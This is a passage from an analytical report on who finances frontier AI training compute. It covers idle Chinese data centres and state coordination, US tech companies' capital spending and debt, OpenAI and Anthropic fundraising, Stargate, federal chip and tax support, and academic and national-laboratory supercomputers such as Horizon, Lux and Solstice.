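Data centres stand idle in China despite a shortage of AI chips, partly because the sites are small. If 100 sites have 1,000 chips each and use a quarter of them, 75,000 chips are idle, but no site can supply a developer that needs 50,000 in one cluster.

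Joining the sites is difficult because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly. If two sites shared the training of a trillion-parameter model and sent each other one 16-bit number per parameter after every step, each would send 16 trillion bits, which would take 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. In tests of BaGuaLu-2, the Tsinghua-led training system, a whole step took about 18 seconds. Developers can compress the data or exchange it less often, but they still need very good connections.

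China's network connections are often not good enough. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates an October 2026 article by Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at a state-backed network laboratory in Nanjing. He writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% brings it close to zero. He calls for better links between east and west and fuller use of western data centres.

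Liu also cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster. If that holds for frontier-sized runs on ordinary commercial links, pooling would become much more useful. But Liu works on such networks himself, and a good result on a test connection doesn't mean existing data centres could match it.

Mixing chips from different makers is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* singles out the difficulty of combining Nvidia's CUDA software and Huawei's CANN in one service. Shared software such as BAAI's FlagOS could help.

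Location matters most for services that need quick responses and for centres without enough local customers. A small centre can still be useful without contributing to frontier training. The Lichuan AI Computing Center, in the mountains of Hubei province, for example, uses cheap hydropower and serves tourism, local government and satellite data companies.

Many organisations also keep their own servers. Schaefer cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put China's use of cloud services at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. State-owned companies and government agencies have long preferred on-site servers, which spreads scarce AI chips over many small installations.

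### The corrections of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) began a national review of data centres. w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025) relays a Reuters report that the government was also preparing a state-run cloud service to sell surplus capacity. BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform* describes a plan to connect more than 7,000 data centres by 2028. New rules set minimum utilisation rates and barred local governments from small projects.

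President Xi Jinping repeated the message when he visited Ulanqab on 16 October 2026. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, he said his greatest worry was disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in and then leaves. He told local governments to build according to their own conditions.

Demand has improved since then. GMT8 Press reports that the bank UBS expects utilisation to hold up, with orders from large cloud companies extending into the second half of 2027. The 20% to 30% figures are therefore a poor guide to the newest centres.

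The risk of overbuilding remains. Ulanqab had 720,000 server racks in October 2026, but only 460,000 were operating. Some of the others may be waiting for equipment. UBS expects the capacity in use at Chinese data centres to grow by 16.5 gigawatts between 2026 and 2028, about a third of the 50 gigawatts under construction or announced. Trivium China (2026) questions whether large provincial expansion plans are compatible with the central government's warnings.

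### Who provides the clusters for leading models?

Large technology companies spend more on data centres than the state plans to. ByteDance raised its 2026 budget for AI capital expenditure from 160 billion to more than 200 billion yuan, according to EqualOcean's *Computing power is productivity*. The new budget is half the average annual spending proposed in the draft state plan.

| Spending | Total | Yearly average |
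|---|---|---|
| Draft state plan for data centres | 2 trillion yuan over five years | $59 billion |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance | $102 billion in 2026 | $102 billion |
| of which ByteDance | More than 200 billion yuan in 2026 | About $29 billion |
| Five American hyperscalers | $764 billion in 2026 | $764 billion |

The joint figures for the Chinese and American companies are Heffernan's projections, given in the second section. If the Chinese total includes ByteDance's larger budget, about $73 billion is left for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together. ByteDance's budget covers data centres around the world, so some of the companies' money is spent outside China.

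ByteDance has set aside about 85 billion yuan ($12.5 billion) for AI chips alone. That would buy roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents at American server prices plus the 60% markup that the AI Futures Project applies for Chinese buyers. Even if ByteDance uses most of them to serve users, the rest could form a large training cluster.

In Ulanqab, for example, Alibaba and Huawei have their own sites, while private operators such as VNET put up buildings and lease capacity to technology groups. ByteDance is the largest source of demand for rented capacity, and sources told Olcott and Wu that DeepSeek and Z.ai were building facilities too. Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc biến thủ phủ khoai tây thành trung tâm AI*, a Vietnamese article, puts DeepSeek's planned campus at 1 gigawatt or more, but no stronger source confirms that figure.

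Private and commercial clusters therefore probably train most of the leading Chinese models. The evidence on spending is fairly good, but developers seldom disclose where a particular training run took place, and some may rent from the state telecoms companies. New state-funded centres are allowed to use only Chinese AI chips, which is a further disadvantage for developers who prefer Nvidia's software.

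The national network is better suited to inference, because a scheduler can divide millions of separate requests among many small sites. An official at the China Center for Information Industry Development, cited by 24 часа, expects inference to make up 85% of China's AI computing capacity by 2030. If he is right, many data centres that are too small for frontier training could still be heavily used.

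## Who pays for frontier training in the United States, and what does the government add?

American companies pay for nearly all frontier training in the United States, using profits, borrowing and investors' money. Four of them (Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) plan capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. The CHIPS Act, the main federal law to support chipmaking, provides $52.7 billion over several years. The government also offers tax rules, federal land and help with electricity that mostly make private construction cheaper or faster.

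### What the largest companies spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the four companies' spending each quarter. The table adds their own results for 2025.

| Company | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
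| Meta | $72 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $410 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Only part of this money pays for AI, and a smaller part pays for training. Amazon spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion on its cloud division, which also serves ordinary business customers. All four companies told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

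Until recently the companies could pay for this from their profits. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, shows that only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter, at $18.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they took in.

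They cover the gap by borrowing and selling securities. According to a Reuters analysis carried in Head Topics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects*, AI-related debt issued in 2026 totals more than $500 billion. Hyperscalers issued $279 billion of it, over 2.5 times as much as in all of 2025. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta has planned to sell $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

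Some of the spending doesn't appear in these totals straight away. Meta is contributing 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Outside investors are providing the rest, about $33 billion, which Meta will pay back by leasing the buildings from 2028 and 2029. By the end of September, Google had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI's Colossus data centres, has the most ambitious plan. It expects to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, more than any of the four companies plans to spend this year. SpaceX listed on the stock market only in June, and it has no advertising or retail business like theirs to pay for it.

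### How OpenAI and Anthropic raise money

OpenAI and Anthropic need money for cloud bills more than for buildings, and they raise it by selling shares.

| Developer | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| OpenAI | November 2026, still open | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | November 2026, stock-market listing | $117.6 billion | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with staff options and similar claims |

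Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) also mentions $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. This was almost certainly the first part of the March round, since $730 billion plus that round's $122 billion is exactly its $852 billion valuation. Adding the February and March totals would therefore count the $110 billion twice.

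OpenAI's autumn round has been harder to fill. The company first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as AI shares fell. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relays a CNBC report that it had reached $15 billion by 12 November. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributes the delay to safety concerns.

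Anthropic's accounts show that it is raising money to pay for computing. Anthropic (2026) reports that in November it received $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven suppliers. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company had already raised $141.1 billion by the end of June. It has promised to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. The November proceeds alone would cover about 20 months of computing at the rate promised for the next 12 months.

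Customers are also paying. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of $81 billion by the end of October, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, so it was close to covering its running costs.

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, about $80 billion. Most of it probably comes from bonds that holders can convert into shares. When a company's value rises, so does the value of what it owes those holders, and the company records the increase as a loss. Business Today attributes the loss mainly to data-centre costs, but Anthropic spent only about $9 billion on computing in those six months.

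### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's March round, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Amazon rents computing to OpenAI and Nvidia makes most of the chips it uses, so two of its suppliers promised about two thirds of the money. Anthropic's private sale followed the same pattern, with Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC buying shares.

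A supplier that invests in a customer gets a share of that customer's growth and makes future orders more likely. But its sales can look stronger than demand from outside the industry would justify. If Nvidia puts $1 billion into a developer that spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $1 billion of sales although no new money has entered the industry. Perera (2026) argues in *THE CONTINUITY STACK*, a personal newsletter, that such deals are sound if businesses and consumers eventually pay enough for the services. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many do, although one of its largest customers is Meta, which is also a big buyer of chips.

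Nvidia has also offered guarantees. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reports that Nvidia cut its planned support for OpenAI's obligations from $250 billion to under $120 billion in August. That month Nvidia also agreed with six financial firms, including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to set up financing for more than $500 billion of AI infrastructure. The agreements are preliminary, and lenders must still approve each project. Campbell, in *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia's $500 Billion Financing Pitch*, presents the announcement as Nvidia's attempt to change its role in financing its customers.

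### From an Oracle share to an Nvidia chip

Oracle's contract with OpenAI shows how investors' money becomes training compute:

1. Investors buy Oracle's shares and bonds. Oracle sold $20 billion of shares in the summer of 2026, then $10 billion of shares and $10 billion of notes in November.
2. Oracle secures the data centres. At its first site for OpenAI, in Abilene, Texas, a company called Crusoe built the halls and Oracle leases them.
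3. Oracle fills the halls with Nvidia servers, the most expensive part of the project. It expects the first of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks for its next Texas site, in Shackelford County, within weeks.
4. OpenAI rents the finished cluster. It trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, at Abilene.
5. OpenAI pays Oracle from its revenue and from what its own investors have put in, including Nvidia.

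On 20 November, Oracle announced that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that the two companies plan 4.5 gigawatts of capacity beyond Abilene. At Epoch AI's US figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $171 billion. The $40 billion from Oracle's two share and bond sales would cover less than a quarter of it.

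The claim can still be true, because Oracle counts credit from its suppliers, can lease buildings that others finance, and starts collecting rent as each part opens. But most of the money depends on other companies keeping their promises, and investors have doubts. ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026) notes that Oracle's shares closed at $101.17 that day, about 13% below the $116 that buyers paid earlier in the month.

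#### What became of Stargate's $500 billion

The Oracle sites belong to Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced at the White House in January 2025. Darth Sahara (2026) recalls in *OpenAI, SoftBank и Oracle вложат до $500 млрд в ИИ-инфраструктуру США* that they promised up to $500 billion over four years, $100 billion of it immediately. The plan was for up to 10 gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion per gigawatt, so the total was at least a plausible price.

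The joint venture that was to spend the money hired no staff and developed no data centre itself, according to reports by Bloomberg and The Information cited in *De constructor a inquilino*, an opinion column in Diario Las Américas. OpenAI now uses the venture's name for all its computing projects and rents capacity from cloud companies. Oracle borrowed tens of billions of dollars for its part, and SoftBank sought loans of $40 billion. Because the money runs through several companies' accounts, no single sum corresponds to the $500 billion.

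The column calls this a quiet collapse and notes that OpenAI cut its planned spending from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion. The first figure covered eight years and the second runs only to 2030, so the yearly average fell by about a third, from $175 billion to $120 billion. Construction has also continued. Abilene is nearly complete, and ServerNews' *Stargate* lists further campuses in Wisconsin, Ohio and New Mexico, though the British and Norwegian projects faltered. Stargate failed as a joint investment fund, but it has produced at least one site large enough to train a frontier model.

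### Federal money for chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, provides $52.7 billion to bring chipmaking back to the United States. Of this, $39 billion is for factory incentives and $11 billion is for research. Most of the rest goes to military chip programmes. The largest awards went to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung.

This government support makes the supply of chips more secure by reducing reliance on Taiwan, where TSMC still makes most advanced AI chips, but it doesn't directly buy computing for training runs. TSMC's subsidised Arizona plant began producing wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but US developers still pay the market price for the chips.

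The act also created an uncapped tax credit for chip factories. It originally refunded 25% of the investment, and Congress raised this to 35% in July 2025 for factories that begin construction by the end of 2026. If companies spent $100 billion on qualifying factories, they would receive $35 billion, nearly as much as the act's whole budget for factory incentives.

In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, using $5.7 billion of CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, so the deal added no new money. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board in most cases. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, which gives Intel a reason to keep control.

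The government's stake in Intel changes how it supports the company, because taxpayers now gain if Intel recovers. The stake has little effect on frontier training for now, because Intel sells few of the accelerators that developers train on. It would matter mainly if Intel's factories later made chips for companies such as Nvidia.

### Tax write-offs for servers

The most valuable federal measure for data-centre owners is probably a tax deferral. Companies normally deduct the cost of servers from their taxable profits in instalments over six tax years. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored an earlier rule that lets them deduct the entire cost in the first year. They pay the same total tax, but later, so the measure works like an interest-free loan.

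On the $26 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt data centre, at the federal tax rate of 21%:

- the normal first-year deduction of 20% lowers the owner's tax bill by $1.1 billion;
- deducting everything at once lowers it by $5.5 billion.

The owner keeps an extra $4.4 billion in the first year and pays it back through higher taxes over the next five. At 8% interest, the delay is worth about $680 million, slightly more than the site's annual electricity costs.

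Google puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking. If all four companies did the same and installed everything in the United States, the rule would let them use their 2026 purchases to postpone up to $80 billion of tax, compared with the normal schedule. The delay would be worth about $12 billion. The true figures are lower, because some of the equipment goes abroad and companies need enough taxable profit to use the deductions. Developers that lose money, such as OpenAI, benefit mainly if their landlords pass the savings on.

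A state's sales-tax exemption can be worth over twice as much as the federal delay, saving the owner $1.6 billion at a 6% rate.

### The AI Action Plan: permits, land, power and exports

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Most are recommendations to agencies, and the plan has no budget of its own. Trump signed three executive orders the same day, including one on data centres and one on exports.

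The first tells agencies to speed up environmental reviews and other federal permits. It applies to data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, which includes any site that could hold a frontier cluster. It also asks agencies to find federal land for these projects. The effect is limited because most data centres stand on private land. American Affairs notes that private investors usually choose the site and local authorities decide on the permits.

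Federal land avoids part of that problem. The Department of Energy offered four of its sites in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The biggest project so far is in Piketon, Ohio, home to a former federal uranium plant. Perera reports that OpenAI is expected to lease 8 gigawatts there for 20 years. Nvidia will back the credit for the land, power and buildings, and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary developing the site.

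The federal government has also helped arrange that project's electricity. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in the area, costing about $33 billion. The plant is among the first projects under Japan's promise, made as part of a trade agreement, to invest $550 billion in the United States. The American president chooses the investments, so the government directed a sum more than half as large as the CHIPS Act to one power plant without asking Congress for the money.

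Other support for electricity is smaller. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will supply about 835 megawatts under a contract with Microsoft. The department also guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing to upgrade transmission lines in the Midwest, and ordered some old power plants to delay closing. In October 2025 it asked the federal energy regulator to write common rules for connecting very large users to the grid.

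The second order promotes exports. It invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign customers, and directs federal lenders to support the packages the government selects. The Commerce Department began consulting industry on the programme in October 2025. Foreign sales can help developers recover the cost of training, but they send scarce chips abroad, so the benefit for training at home is uncertain.

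The plan also recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He cannot overturn a state law by executive order, so the outcome depends on judges or Congress.

### The government as a customer

In the summer of 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic earns more than $200 million a day at its October 2026 rate. Civilian agencies have paid even less than the Department of Defense. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1 per agency, mainly to win users.

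Cloud contracts are larger. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a 2022 military cloud contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. That ceiling is about 1% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, and much of the contract is unrelated to AI. Federal purchases can help a company's reputation, but they don't finance its frontier training.

### Private enterprise or industrial policy?

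The four companies plan to spend an average of about $2 billion a day in 2026, so they would spend the equivalent of the whole CHIPS Act in 26 days.

| Federal measure | Amount | Compared with $730 billion of company spending |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, all years | $52.7 billion | 7% |
| CHIPS Act, average over five years | $10.5 billion a year | 1.4% |
| Intel stake, from existing programmes | $8.9 billion | 1.2% |
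| Write-offs on 2026 purchases, tax postponed | Up to $80 billion | 11% |
| Write-offs on 2026 purchases, value of the delay | Up to $12 billion | 1.7% |
| Four defence AI contracts | Up to $0.8 billion | 0.1% |

Even the largest American companies benefit from tax relief, federal land and government-backed power projects. The government is more involved in chipmaking, where it pays part of the cost of new factories and owns a share of Intel. The American system is therefore not purely private, although its defenders sometimes describe it that way.

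The opposite claim, that the United States has adopted industrial policy without calling it that, is true of chip factories but only partly true of training. Congress chose the chip industry and paid it to build in the United States. The government has said it wants more data centres, but it doesn't decide which developers get chips or which models they train. American Affairs notes that the United States has no national computing vouchers for start-ups and no system for directing work to particular regions, both of which China has.

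The timing also suggests that federal support did not cause the boom. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, before the new write-offs and the Action Plan, and their spending grew by more than 60% in 2025. Tax relief worth 2% or 3% of a server's price can't explain growth that large, though faster grid connections might let some sites open years earlier.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend the 35% chip-factory credit to AI data centres and servers. On $26 billion of servers, the credit would be worth $9.1 billion, 13 times the benefit of the write-off. In November its finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for chips, which would have shifted part of the risk from investors to taxpayers. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, and OpenAI said it was not seeking guarantees for its data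 centres.

### What could interrupt the money

That risk became more visible in autumn 2026. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* describes slower growth in the advertising and retail businesses that pay for much of the construction. Google's own AI answers reduce its search income because they bring in less advertising revenue per query. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in October, although its cloud sales had more than doubled.

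On 20 November, the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its peak. NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama* reports that Nvidia fell 14% that day, after Reuters reported an investigation into its accounting. Anthropic had completed the largest listing on record the day before. The listing shows that investors will still finance a leading developer, but OpenAI's smaller round suggests they have become more careful about the price.

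Borrowers without large profits are in a weaker position. Bond investors measure risk by the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a very safe one. Over three months, the median spread rose by 1.18 percentage points for data-centre projects, compared with 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. If an owner borrowed the full $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, an extra 1.18 points would add about $450 million a year in interest, equal to three quarters of the site's annual electricity bill.

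CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, would have to pay about 17.5% interest on new unsecured bonds. It plans to borrow against its Nvidia chips instead, at 7% to 7.5%. Lenders accept the lower rate because they can take the chips if CoreWeave fails to pay, but those chips will lose value quickly as newer ones appear.

If such companies ran into trouble, the developers that rent computing from them would be affected too. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that its suppliers depend on outside finance, and that it might receive computing late, at a higher price or not at all if that finance were no longer available. Hyperscalers could gain in relative terms because they already own most of the capacity. A downturn in lending would probably concentrate frontier training in fewer companies before stopping it.

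Voters may also slow construction. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 in early November to midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. According to Head Topics' *S&P 500 enters correction as AI stock sell-off deepens*, the new governors of Texas and Georgia have promised to stop new construction. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' reports, so the exact terms are uncertain. A halt in Texas would greatly affect future sites, but Oracle's Shackelford campus already has its permits.

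Grid connections cause delays even where residents agree. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finds that new American power plants have recently taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to operating, more than twice as long as a large data centre takes to build. Developers therefore build their own gas plants on site, as Stargate's partners have done. Abilene opened quickly, but bad weather disrupted its power supply early on. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity, even though it had the money.

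## What can American universities and national laboratories train?

The largest academic supercomputer in the United States could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 if one project had the whole machine for three months. But hundreds of teams share such machines, and a frontier run takes thousands of times more computing than an ordinary research team gets. The national laboratories plan bigger machines, but those plans depend heavily on private money, and the largest planned machine has no delivery date.

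### How universities lost the frontier

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current boom, on two gaming GPUs in about a week. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic groups produced most of the largest models in the early 2010s but only about a tenth of them a decade later. Purely academic teams became rarer in the topics that need the most computing, especially large language models, and many academics turned to studying models that companies had already trained.

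Training compute grew several-fold a year while research grants did not, and companies could offer scientists both chips and higher salaries. Besiroglu and colleagues show that the two trends coincided, but not that a lack of chips drove academics away. Their main concern is that fewer people outside the companies can now examine influential models. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* quotes a late-2024 Stanford policy brief that found that no university could match industry's frontier systems. The *AI Index* counted one notable model made by a university alone in 2025, which is consistent with that finding.

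The newest academic machine is Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, reports that it has 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and that the National Science Foundation (NSF) regards it as its biggest computing investment so far. The centre now has nearly 5,500 GPUs and more computing power than any other American university.

Horizon's advertised speed on 16-bit numbers is 20 exaflops, or 5 petaflops per chip. That is twice what a Blackwell chip achieves in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, so the figure probably assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and that normal training rarely uses. Halving it gives 10 exaflops. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, the whole machine would deliver:

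10 × 10¹⁸ × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Three months on the whole of Horizon would provide more computing than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, and about 6% of its estimate for Grok 4. But Horizon also has to serve earthquake scientists, astronomers and biologists, so a single team is unlikely to get the whole machine for that long.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computing, models and data. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. The partners contribute in kind, for example with computing time or access to their models. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

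The pilot reached more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900 after two and a half years, so the pilot was adding them almost twice as fast in the following year.

In September 2026 NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre, with the Texas centre as its partner. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offers one award of up to $35 million in total, or $7 million a year, so Tech Brew was mistaken when it reported in 2025 that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year.

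The award pays for a national web portal, user support, training and coordination, because NSF's terms rule out using it to acquire or operate computing hardware for researchers' projects. In January 2023, a federal task force had proposed a far larger programme, costing $2.6 billion over six years. NAIRR's computing capacity still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

#### What an allocation can train

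Allocations vary widely. As an illustration, take a project that receives 10,000 hours on H100 chips, equal to one eight-chip server for about seven weeks. At 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

With that much compute, a team could train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. The example run in the first section, with 100,000 H100s for 90 days, would use about 20,000 times as much compute.

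Even under a more generous arrangement, in which NSF divided a full year of Horizon equally among 900 teams, each team would get about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

### The Genesis Mission

The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, some of which house the country's fastest supercomputers. In November 2025 President Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Its projects apply AI to problems such as fusion power, new materials and river forecasting, and they also train models, mostly specialised ones.

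#### The budget

The Genesis Mission has no single budget. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy announced $320 million of investments in December 2025 and later issued a call for projects worth at least $293 million, but would not estimate the total cost. The Institute for Progress's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* traces most of the money to the department's ordinary research budget. Congress added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency in 2025.

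The largest figure is from July 2026, when the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) combined commitments from more than 15 agencies. Even if the whole sum were new money for computing, it would equal two and a half days of the capital expenditure that the four largest American spenders plan for 2026.

For 2027 the administration requested another $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The White House budget links the request to seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. According to the American Institute of Physics, the money would pay for operating the machines, upgrading laboratories and some quantum research, and would come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects.

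The same request would cut the department's Office of Science by $1.11 billion. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) shows that biological and environmental research would lose more than half its budget. The House spending bill instead gave the new office no funding and slightly raised the Office of Science's budget.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the programme's director, Darío Gil, disputes accounts of research funds being diverted to Genesis. In its 2027 request, the administration seeks about as much for the AI office as it would take from the Office of Science. This does not prove diversion, since the new money formally comes from hydrogen funding.

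#### Partner companies

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia and AMD (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The agreements record an interest in working together and do not commit the companies to particular sums. The department later published a longer list that omits Anthropic, without giving a reason.

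A wider consortium had more than 340 members by July 2026, including 142 universities. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports that Microsoft pledged $60 million, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. If researchers spent all the credits on chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, they would get a combined 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about enough to train GPT-4 once. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* cites Gil's count of 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, with $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners. Companies usually value such gifts at list price, so the real cost to them may be lower.

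### Who owns the new machines?

The department used to buy its supercomputers. Under Genesis it shares the cost with chipmakers and cloud companies, and gives up part of the computing time in return.

Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, is the first machine built this way. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge explains in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that the laboratory leases and operates Lux and supplies the space, power and cooling. AMD provides most of the components and some of the funding. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* reports that about half of the 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis and the rest to AMD. A node is a server, and each one in Lux has eight chips. AMD's half is for sale, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*.

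The public half of Lux would deliver about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. Dozens of projects may have to share it.

| Machine | Accelerators | Who pays | Who may use it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (Texas) | 4,000 Nvidia | NSF | American researchers | Open to early users |
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Over 4,000 AMD | Energy Department and AMD | Half for Genesis, half for AMD | Open |
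| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia | Shared with Nvidia and Oracle | Researchers, with computing shared with industry | Due in 2026, opening not confirmed |
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 Nvidia | Unsettled, probably mostly private investors | Researchers, with computing shared with industry | No delivery date |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD | Energy Department and AMD | Terms not announced | Due in 2028 |

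Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) puts the combined deal for Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. The ownership of Equinox and Solstice is less clear. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes shared investment and shared computing power, but does not give a price or say how computing time will be divided. It states that researchers will use both machines to train new frontier models for open science.

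Solstice is the only one large enough for that by recent standards. With 100,000 Blackwell chips running for 90 days, it could deliver nearly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than was used to train Grok 4. But it is not yet funded. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the laboratory was asking companies how to finance a centre with 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia as the main partner. The first phase alone needs at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. The centre is very probably Solstice, since the laboratory, the supplier and the number of chips all match. Investors who put in $6 billion will expect paying customers, so scientists may get only part of the machine.

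### Why Solstice's exaflops don't belong on the TOP500 list

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan in California with 1.809. Nvidia expects Solstice and Equinox together to reach 2,200 exaflops, which appears to be about a thousand times LineShine's speed.

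The two kinds of figure differ in three ways:

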